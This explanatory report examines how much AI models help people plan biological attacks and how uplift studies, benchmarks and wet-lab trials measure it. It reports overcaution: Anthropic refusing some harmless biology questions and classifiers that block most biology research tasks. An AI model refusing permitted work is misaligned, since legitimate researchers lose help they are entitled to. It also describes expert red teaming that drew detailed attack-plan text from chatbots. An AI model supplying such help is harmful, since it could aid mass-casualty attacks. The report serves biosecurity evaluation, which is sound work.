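# How much human expertise AI-assisted biological weapon planning still needs, and what that means for misuse risk

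## What AI uplift means and what is in dispute

AI uplift is how much better a person performs with access to an AI model than a similar person does without it. In research on biological weapons, the term means how much closer a model brings someone to making or using such a weapon. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that write answers to whatever a user types. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can write fluently, and often correctly, about virology and laboratory methods. A person still has to write the request, judge the answer and act on it, and nobody has settled how much skill that takes.

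The world has seen only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, most of them fairly small, and most experts consider a major catastrophe unlikely, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times investigation by Gabriel Dance syndicated in The Star. The article, published in late April, set off the clearest public argument so far about what chatbots add to the danger.

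### The dispute of April 2026

AI companies hire outside scientists to test their models for dangerous abilities, a practice called expert red teaming. Some of these scientists gave the Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations that they considered detailed attack plans. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one model had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". He would not name its maker, citing a confidentiality agreement. He said the company added some guardrails after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied other transcripts.

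In their replies, as The Star carried them, the companies disputed how useful the text was, but not that their models had written it. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would "need to act". She acknowledged that AI did pose risks and that Anthropic refuses some harmless biology questions as a precaution. An OpenAI spokesperson said one exchange did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google's biologists judged that the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, contained public and harmless information, and the company said its newest models no longer answer the more serious requests.

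The specialists quoted in the article agree with each other more than the companies and their critics do. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical detail in some chats could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the job to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he too was worried about experienced people using AI. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much expertise the user has. One scientist, who asked for anonymity, had received a long laboratory protocol from a Google tool and judged it not entirely accurate but still a significant help to someone with bad intentions. He could see the errors because he is a scientist, but we can't tell from a transcript whether the person he had in mind could see them.

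The article withheld the details, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check either reading. The alarmed reading has spread further in policy circles. A February 2026 commentary from RAND, an American research institute, states as fact that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have come down. The sceptics quoted by the Times answer that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Both claims depend on how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and a transcript shows only what happened with it.

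### Uplift as a counterfactual

AI uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what the web, books and colleagues already allow. If *p₁* is the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds at a task with the model and *p₀* is the chance for the same kind of person without it, uplift is the difference *p₁* − *p₀*. Researchers also report the risk ratio, *p₁* / *p₀*.

A model can give correct answers without providing much uplift. Suppose a beginner asks a model why her sourdough came out dense and correctly learns that the dough had not fermented long enough. Her cookbook says the same, so perhaps she only saved two minutes. Perhaps she can't tell by touch when dough has fermented long enough, so her next loaf is dense too. Or her oven may also run cold, so fixing the dough isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 beginners with cookbooks and the web bake an acceptable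 loaf within a month, and that 63 of 100 similar beginners do so when they also have a model. Even if every answer the model gave was right, the uplift is only three percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.05. A model that makes many mistakes can still provide real uplift if it leads beginners to abandon a recipe that never works.

Whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio matters most when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the success rate but adds only 0.2 percentage points. For a weapon that could kill on a large scale, that tripling might matter a great deal, but a trial with a few dozen participants would almost certainly miss it.

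The "without" side also needs a date, because the web of 2026 is full of AI. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares its models with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it assessed in April 2026. (A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model.) Comparing with a fixed year captures everything AI has added since then. It is a poor measure of what one more release adds to the models people already have, which is the more useful figure for a company deciding whether to release. Two people can quote very different uplift for the same model and both be right, if one compares it with the tools of 2021 and the other with those of last month.

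When experts grade a model by hand, the scoring scale itself includes a comparison with other sources of help. Anthropic had its red teamers score Mythos Preview from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 1 meant the sort of summary a junior specialist could write, and a 3 meant guidance as good as a consultation with a knowledgeable specialist. A 4 was for the kind of rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Comparing the model with human advisers is a sensible way to think about uplift, but the scores record experts' opinions of the help, not whether anyone succeeded with it.

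Safeguards also affect how much help a user gets from a model. To prevent dangerous answers, developers train the model to refuse and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and hand the request to another model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Safety testers often use a version with the refusals removed, so their results show what a model can do, and an ordinary user will usually get less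 help. Safeguards can fail, though, and in the Times investigation Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, likened them to a flimsy wooden fence.

### Four parts of the human contribution

"Expertise" is too coarse a word for what the person brings, so this report divides the human contribution into choosing what to ask, judging the answers, doing the physical work, and organising people and resources. The companies and the trials do not use this division in this form.

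Choosing what to ask involves picking a goal that could work, breaking it into steps and noticing which step is missing. Relman's account suggests that a model may help with this, since the model he used volunteered things he had not requested. However, in a trial that Anthropic ran with PhD-level biologists, graders found cases where Mythos Preview elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it, so a person who starts from a bad premise may only get a more detailed version of it.

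Judging the answers means telling a sound step from a wrong one. Anthropic's red teamers reported that the same model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established procedure, so users cannot judge an answer by its tone. Several also concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, but one warned that this impression may partly come from users missing errors outside their own field. Although only one person raised it, this caveat deserves more weight than usual because it applies to any study that asks people how helpful a model was.

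The physical work happens in a wet lab, where people handle biological material and not only data. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic says of its own virology test that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even if a written protocol earned a perfect score.

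Organising people and resources includes money, premises, time, recruitment and keeping a project going when experiments fail. It gets the least attention of the four and is the hardest to test, since no trial can ethically recreate it. Chatbots can help with planning and logistics, as the Times pointed out, but they cannot make a collaborator trustworthy.

If a project needs all four, help with one raises the chance of success only as far as the others allow. If the parts are independent, the overall chance is the product of their probabilities. Doubling the first from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the total, but if the third is 0.01, the total cannot exceed one per cent. In real projects, the parts affect one another. Better judgment of a plan reduces the laboratory work, and a well-funded team can hire people with the practical skills it lacks. Agents, which are language models that use software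 tools and carry out several steps without a person directing each one, make asking and judging harder to separate, because the software chooses its own next question and checks its own result.

### Whom the company thresholds describe

AI companies have written some of these distinctions into their safety policies as capability thresholds, which require stronger protections once a model reaches them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

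CB-1 concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model has this capability if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, such weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree.

CB-2 applies to a model that can do the job of the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons with potential harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model meets Anthropic's test if a well-resourced team could use it to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number (hundreds) of world-leading specialists, whom the team would have needed if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Such a team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes.

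The CB-2 wording is new. In April the threshold was still defined by significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and by damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded then that many models already met it on a very literal reading, simply because they make people more productive. The new wording requires the model to replace the specialist, not just speed up the team, but it lowers the amount of damage the weapon must be able to cause.

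The counterpart to CB-1 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the "High" level. A model reaches it if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone "with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat "without human intervention". The second criterion is the only one of all these definitions that leaves none of the technical work to humans. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording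 may change.

In these policies, "novice" means someone with modest training rather than a random member of the public, and "expert" can mean anyone from a recent PhD to one of a few hundred people in the world. CB-1 and "High" concern novices who lack knowledge. CB-2 concerns a team that already has money, trained staff and an organisation but cannot find the one adviser it needs. Anthropic's novice threshold is broader than OpenAI's because it covers deployment as well as creation.

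Neither company attaches a number to "significantly" or "meaningful", so their decisions rest on judgment. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Several other developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. These restrictions are precautions and do not prove that the models provide uplift.

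### How much, and how fast

The next questions are how much of each of the four parts AI now supplies and how fast that share is growing. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and her colleague Claire Dillavou write in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that nobody knows the answer to a version of the first question, which is how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. They think AI helps mainly with knowledge, which is alarming if knowledge is most of the barrier. If it is only a small part, even a perfect adviser would change little for a beginner.

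The answer to the second question depends heavily on what one counts. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on set research scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. The increase in time saved is large, but these figures are estimates and compare two product lines, so they do not give a clean growth rate. The same graders found subtle but pervasive failures of judgment, much like those of earlier models, and no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

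## How studies measure the help a model gives

Researchers measure a model's help in four main ways. They ask it fixed questions, have specialists probe it (red teaming), have people write plans with and without it, or have people do laboratory work with and without it. The later methods are generally slower and more expensive, but closer to the misuse people worry about. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that safety testing relies on fixed question sets and red teaming, and argue that measuring what people can do with a model should be standard practice.

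### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Specialists write the questions, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Scores also depend on how answers are marked. If a question has several correct answers, the marker can require the exact set or give partial credit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports edit distance, the number of answers one would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. A model that gives three of four correct answers and no wrong ones scores zero if the exact set is required, but its edit distance is only one.

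Benchmarks test whether a model has the knowledge that a person would need to judge an answer. They don't test the ability to choose what to ask, because an expert has already chosen the questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that the questions are full of technical terms, and that a beginner might not know how to phrase them or what to ask next. Benchmarks also leave out the physical work and the organising. Researchers can turn a benchmark into an uplift study by giving half a group of beginners the model and having everyone answer the same questions, but this still tests only work done on a computer.

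For some years, benchmarks helped rule out danger, because a company whose model scored below specialists could reasonably say that it was no substitute for one. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument. But a high score doesn't prove that a model can replace a specialist, because making something in a laboratory takes more than answering questions.

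### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, a specialist spends some time questioning a model, asking whatever seems promising, following up, and changing approach when the model gets stuck. The specialist then writes an opinion or gives a rating, as Anthropic's red teamers did on their scale from 0 to 4. This covers more ground than a fixed test and can reveal things the test's writers hadn't thought of.

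But the specialist does the asking and the judging, so the exercise can't show how a beginner would manage either. Nor is there usually anyone doing the same task without the model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, consider red teaming valuable for proving that a dangerous capability exists but insufficient to show that a model systematically helps non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

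### Graded planning trials

In a planning trial, participants write a plan for a hypothetical attack, some with a model and some with only the web, and experts grade the plans. The trial tests asking and judging, plus the part of organising that people can do on paper. Participants don't obtain any materials or handle any equipment.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a large study of this kind covering all four weapon types. For the biological part, they wanted people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. Biology graduates were too qualified, although Anthropic's CB-1 threshold counts them as having a basic technical background.

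The study had three groups. Group A wrote plans without the model on one day and revised them with it on another, group B only wrote plans without it, and group C had the model from the start. Comparing C's plans with the unassisted plans of A and B measures "generative uplift", the help in writing a plan from scratch. Comparing A's revised plans with its earlier ones measures "revisionist uplift", the help in improving an existing plan. Because no group revised its plans without the model, some of the revisionist uplift may come from having a second day to think.

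The graders did not know which group a plan came from. Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success as a percentage. A separate panel judged how practical each plan was, including the chance that security forces would intervene. The researchers had decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. This matters because each plan gets many scores, and some will nearly always be higher.

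Averaging rubric scores like these can hide a fatal error. If nine steps of a hypothetical ten-step plan score 10 out of 10 and the other scores 0, the average is 9, but the plan fails if the bad step is essential. Some graders therefore also count critical failures, errors they think would each be enough to make the plan fail. This count is a better indication than the average of whether a plan would work, but two critical failures are not twice as bad as one if either is fatal, and a plan with none may still fail for reasons no grader noticed. The count also depends on how strict the graders are and whether they expect the user to catch the mistake.

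### Wet-lab trials

A wet-lab trial measures how people perform in the laboratory instead of relying on graders' opinions. Hong and colleagues describe the largest public one, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly gave about half of them access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in addition to the web. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless substitutes and together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

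Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Instruments measured whether each sample met a numerical standard. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across groups so that the assessors couldn't guess who had used a model. The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Since few people might finish all three, each task also had a milestone for partial progress, and the researchers later split four tasks into 22 smaller steps.

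The trial tests asking, judging and physical work together, so researchers can't tell from a failure alone which of them went wrong, though chat logs help. Organising is largely untested, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises instead of running one project from start to finish.

Other laboratory studies have had ten participants or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), reports that it was too small for statistically significant results. It suggests that such studies focus on how the help works, which seems a better use of so few participants than testing for significance.

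### Ratios, differences and sample sizes

Trials report uplift as the risk difference, *p₁* − *p₀*, or the risk ratio, *p₁* / *p₀*, where *p₁* is the success rate with the model and *p₀* the rate without it. The risk ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises beginners' success from 1% to 4% on a hard task and from 20% to 80% on an easier one. The risk ratio is 4 for both tasks, but the model adds 3 successes per 100 people on the hard task, where 96 still fail, and 60 on the easier one, where most now succeed.

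Some papers report a third figure, the odds ratio, which compares *p* / (1 − *p*) between the groups. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, and larger than it when success is common and the model helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that beginners with a model were 4.16 times as accurate, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a difference of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 and the interval printed beside it are almost certainly for the odds ratio.

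How many people a trial needs depends on both rates. Two conventions set the standard of proof. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that, if the model made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one about 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that, if the assumed effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of people per group is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

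where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025. Dividing one by the other gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives 431. A slightly more careful version of the formula, used for the table below, gives 435.

| Success without model | Success with model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
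|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 | about 425 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | about 435 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | about 150 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4 | about 10 |

The sample size a study needs depends mostly on the difference in success rates between groups, because *n* grows with the inverse of its square. Studies therefore need the largest samples when successes are rare and the absolute gain is modest, as one would expect if beginners attempt something very hard.

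Most real studies are much smaller than the first rows of the table require. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other fields. The median study they discussed had 110 participants. Split into two groups of 55, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate only if it rose from 5% to almost 25%.

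### What a null result can exclude

Active Site's trial was reasonably planned but had too little statistical power because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They assumed that 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. With a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and a target of 90% power, they needed about 75 people per group and recruited accordingly. Only 5 of 76 people finished with the web alone, and 4 of 77 finished with a model. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that base rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula above, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself.

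A standard 95% interval for the risk difference, calculated from those counts, runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The 21.6-point rise that the designers had planned for is far outside that interval, but a 5-point rise is inside it and would have increased the success rate by about three-quarters. The trial is therefore informative, but it doesn't show that models gave beginners no help.

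Smaller trials leave more uncertainty. If 30 people with a model all fail, their true chance of success could still be nearly 10% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people). That is not reassuring when the task is making a weapon. Even a null result from a large trial applies only to people, tasks and models like those tested.

Hong and colleagues use two kinds of interval. Their 95% *confidence* interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks is 0.24 to 2.62. Over many repeated trials, intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.24 and 2.62. A 95% *credible* interval does have that meaning, but only if one accepts the statistical model and its prior, the analysts' assumptions about likely values before seeing the data.

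The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this sort, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This interval, which is for a hypothetical new task, has the same upper end as the interval for finishing the three particular tasks only by coincidence. Pooling makes better use of sparse data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so the pooled estimate deserves somewhat less trust than the outcome they had registered in advance.

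### Choices that push the result up or down

A large trial can still measure the wrong thing. Uplift is the gap in success rate between participants who have the model and those who don't, so it helps to separate factors that change this gap from factors that change both groups' success rates by the same amount.

Leaving refusals on usually shrinks the gap between participants with and without the model, because those using it lose time on blocked requests. That is appropriate for estimating how much a particular release will help ordinary users, but not for a worst-case estimate. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers.

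Weak elicitation, where participants get less from a model than they could, also lowers the measured uplift. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and some barely used the models at all. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, the one task where the researchers could check this, which suggests that better use might not have raised uplift much. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. Training can also inflate the measured uplift if only the model group receives it, because the lessons may teach some biology. Active Site therefore trained everyone before assigning groups.

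Paid participants are less motivated than a determined attacker. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with experience of such trials and, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend decent hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones, but money can't reproduce years of obsession. Low motivation probably lowers success in both groups. It could raise or lower the measured uplift, because a determined person might get more out of a model or might have found the answer without one.

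When a trial supplies the materials, participants are more likely to succeed than they would be outside it, so the raw success rates are too high to use as real-world odds. The measured uplift may be too low, because the trial doesn't measure any help a model could give with finding materials or setting up a laboratory.

People in the comparison group can break the rules by using AI, or come across AI text in search results. Either would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the web-only group still admitted occasional use. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The trial also barred both groups from posting on forums or messaging anyone, which a real novice would surely do.

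Lenient graders raise everyone's scores, which can hide a real improvement if the unassisted plans already score near the top of the scale. It is worse if graders are lenient only towards fluent prose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can raise scores through fluency or length alone, and hiding the group labels only partly solves this because experienced graders may recognise a chatbot's style. If several experts grade the same plan and the study publishes how far they agree, readers can at least see how much the scores depend on the individual grader.

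Finally, the models tested may be outdated by the time a study is published. Active Site ran its trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time the companies had released stronger models. The models available to participants also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. If newer models help more and users have become better at prompting them, the published figure understates current uplift.

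### What it takes to run a trial

A METR post by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial draws five lessons from it, presented as personal views. The most practical is that such trials are too slow for many release decisions, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quick benchmarks used in between are still informative. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards afterwards. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone run a copy, once it has published them.

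The trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. According to the post, skilled people are scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for over a year. These figures slightly understate the relative cost of trials, because a benchmark can be rerun on every new model for very little money. METR responds that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs are closer than they look.

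Studies of expert teams working on novel threats would be much harder to run, because the teams are difficult to recruit and there is no settled definition of success. The post also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real-world effects, and it advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. I put the most weight on the warning about studying experts, because CB-2 concerns such teams and the one large laboratory trial tested beginners.

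### The complaint that the tests are not standardised

Developers mostly design, run and report their own tests, and critics have objected to all three practices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology, and called for more rigorous methods. Its conclusion is dated because models have improved a great deal since then, but the complaint about methods has persisted.

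McCaslin and colleagues found that companies' model reports often omit basic details of how they ran a test. OpenAI, for instance, changed a published benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the benchmark, but outsiders can't compare the scores with anyone else's unless the company documents it. Human trials are rarer. In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only Anthropic with one. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. By the arithmetic above, groups of that size can detect only very large effects.

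Studies use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Studies also differ in how they define a novice and which comparison groups they use, so ratios from different studies can't sensibly be ranked together. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends reporting results separately for each kind of user.

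Some of the secrecy and variation in these studies can be defended. Full publication could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show the sensitive details to an independent body and print its statement in the report. Tests also need to vary to some extent, because a test for beginners working with known agents would be useless for assessing an expert team designing something new. Secrecy is harder to defend when it covers whole studies. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were expected to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

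Several groups have proposed common rules for these studies. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, but it does not assess the benchmark's quality and offers only preliminary advice on human trials. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to specify the participants, threat and threshold in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials, including a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%. At the stricter level, a trial designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would need about 735 people per group instead of 435. The largest public wet-lab trial had 153 people in total.

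## What a human operator adds on questions and computer tasks

Written questions and computer tasks involve no physical materials, so a person contributes only by choosing what to ask and judging the answers. Researchers can measure that contribution by also running the model alone. On several tests, the model alone scored higher than beginners using models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues, several of them from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Each question gives a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

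In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, experts got 22.2% of the test questions right. They had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resources but could not use language models or consult colleagues.

This sounds worse than it is, because the marking is all-or-nothing. An expert who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time gets all seven right on 21% of questions (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Questions in this format had between 4 and 10 statements, so guessing would score about 6% on the shortest and 0.1% on the longest. Beginners with models scored 27.7%, while those with only the web scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing.

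o3 beat nearly all the virologists on this test, and companies have since switched to their own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes one that uses working scientists' protocols to test whether a model can predict how a change to a protocol affects the result. GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The data are proprietary, which keeps the answers out of the models' training material but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores or comparing them with an expert's.

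### Beginners with models against experts

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, measured what beginners could do with several models and plenty of time. Six of the eight sets of tasks consisted of written questions, including the VCT and two similar tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The other two involved programming. Participants had up to an hour and a half for each VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest programming exercise.

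Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the web. Their degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the programming tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without models. Those with models could switch between products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare the answers.

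Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets, with an overall odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gap was on a programming task, where the average score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them, though only about 15 people attempted it. On another programming task, everyone scored zero.

Four of the sets had an expert baseline, and beginners with models beat it on three. They scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where experts scored 31.0%, and they also beat experts on the VCT. Experts won on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. However, the beginners had at least three times as long per question. The comparison shows that a beginner with a model and an hour and a half can match an expert with half an hour and no model, but not how much better the expert would have done with the same help.

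All the written-test results also depend on just ten people. Most were staff paid by the hour, and some of the study's participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. In so small a group, one or two skilled users can move an average noticeably. I̶n̶

 the study's favour, each of the ten worked both with and without models, so differences in ability between them should largely cancel out.

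The 13-hour virology exercise was the only set without a gain. People with models averaged 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference well within chance. Everyone had received the published paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what a model could have contributed, since participants only had to understand the key source, not find it. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If it is right, a model helps a beginner less once somebody knowledgeable has provided the right paper.

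### Why models did better alone

The researchers also gave many of the questions directly to the models.

| Test | Beginners with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

A simple formula shows how a person can lower the score. Suppose a model answers a share *m* of questions correctly. The user replaces a share *r* of its correct answers with wrong ones, and repairs a share *s* of its wrong answers. The accuracy of the pair is then

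*a* = *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

The person helps only if they fix more wrong answers than they lose correct ones. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, *m* was 0.492 and *a* was 0.253. If beginners fixed no wrong answers, they must have lost nearly half of the correct ones (*r* ≈ 0.49), and if they fixed some, they lost even more.

This overstates how often people rejected good advice. The beginners did not always use the strongest model, and they may have asked about a question in pieces, whereas the researchers gave the models the whole question in the test's format. Marking was also all-or-nothing, so a user who changed one tick out of ten lost credit for the entire answer. But choosing a model and asking it the question are also part of the human contribution, so losses at those steps still count towards the gap between what the models could do and what people got out of them.

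Most participants did more than copy the models' output. Zhang and colleagues found signs of checking in 83.1% of cases, and uncertainty about conflicting answers from different models in 51.9%. (The paper presents these as shares of participants, but the percentages fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.) Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is expected when the model's answers are better than the user's own, but deferring is poor general advice because a beginner can't tell in which fields that is true.

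Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps with more open-ended problems. The evidence for this is thin. Each of the 18 questions was attempted by only one person, so the participants' score of 27.8% means five correct answers, about one more than the best model's score would give. A few participants had also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

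Having a model made participants more confident, which was only partly justified. Those with models gave many more high-confidence answers, and their answers at a given confidence level were more likely to be correct. But when participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without, so a beginner who acted only when completely sure would still have been wrong more often than right.

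People were also poor judges of how the models had helped them. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named detecting errors. Yet the researchers' analysis of the written responses found that people with models corrected major errors much more often, with no clear change in how often they explained things independently. The estimate for error correction is very imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points, and a language model classified the responses. Still, the result is another reason to prefer measured performance to users' own reports of what helped.

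### How far the scores bear on misuse

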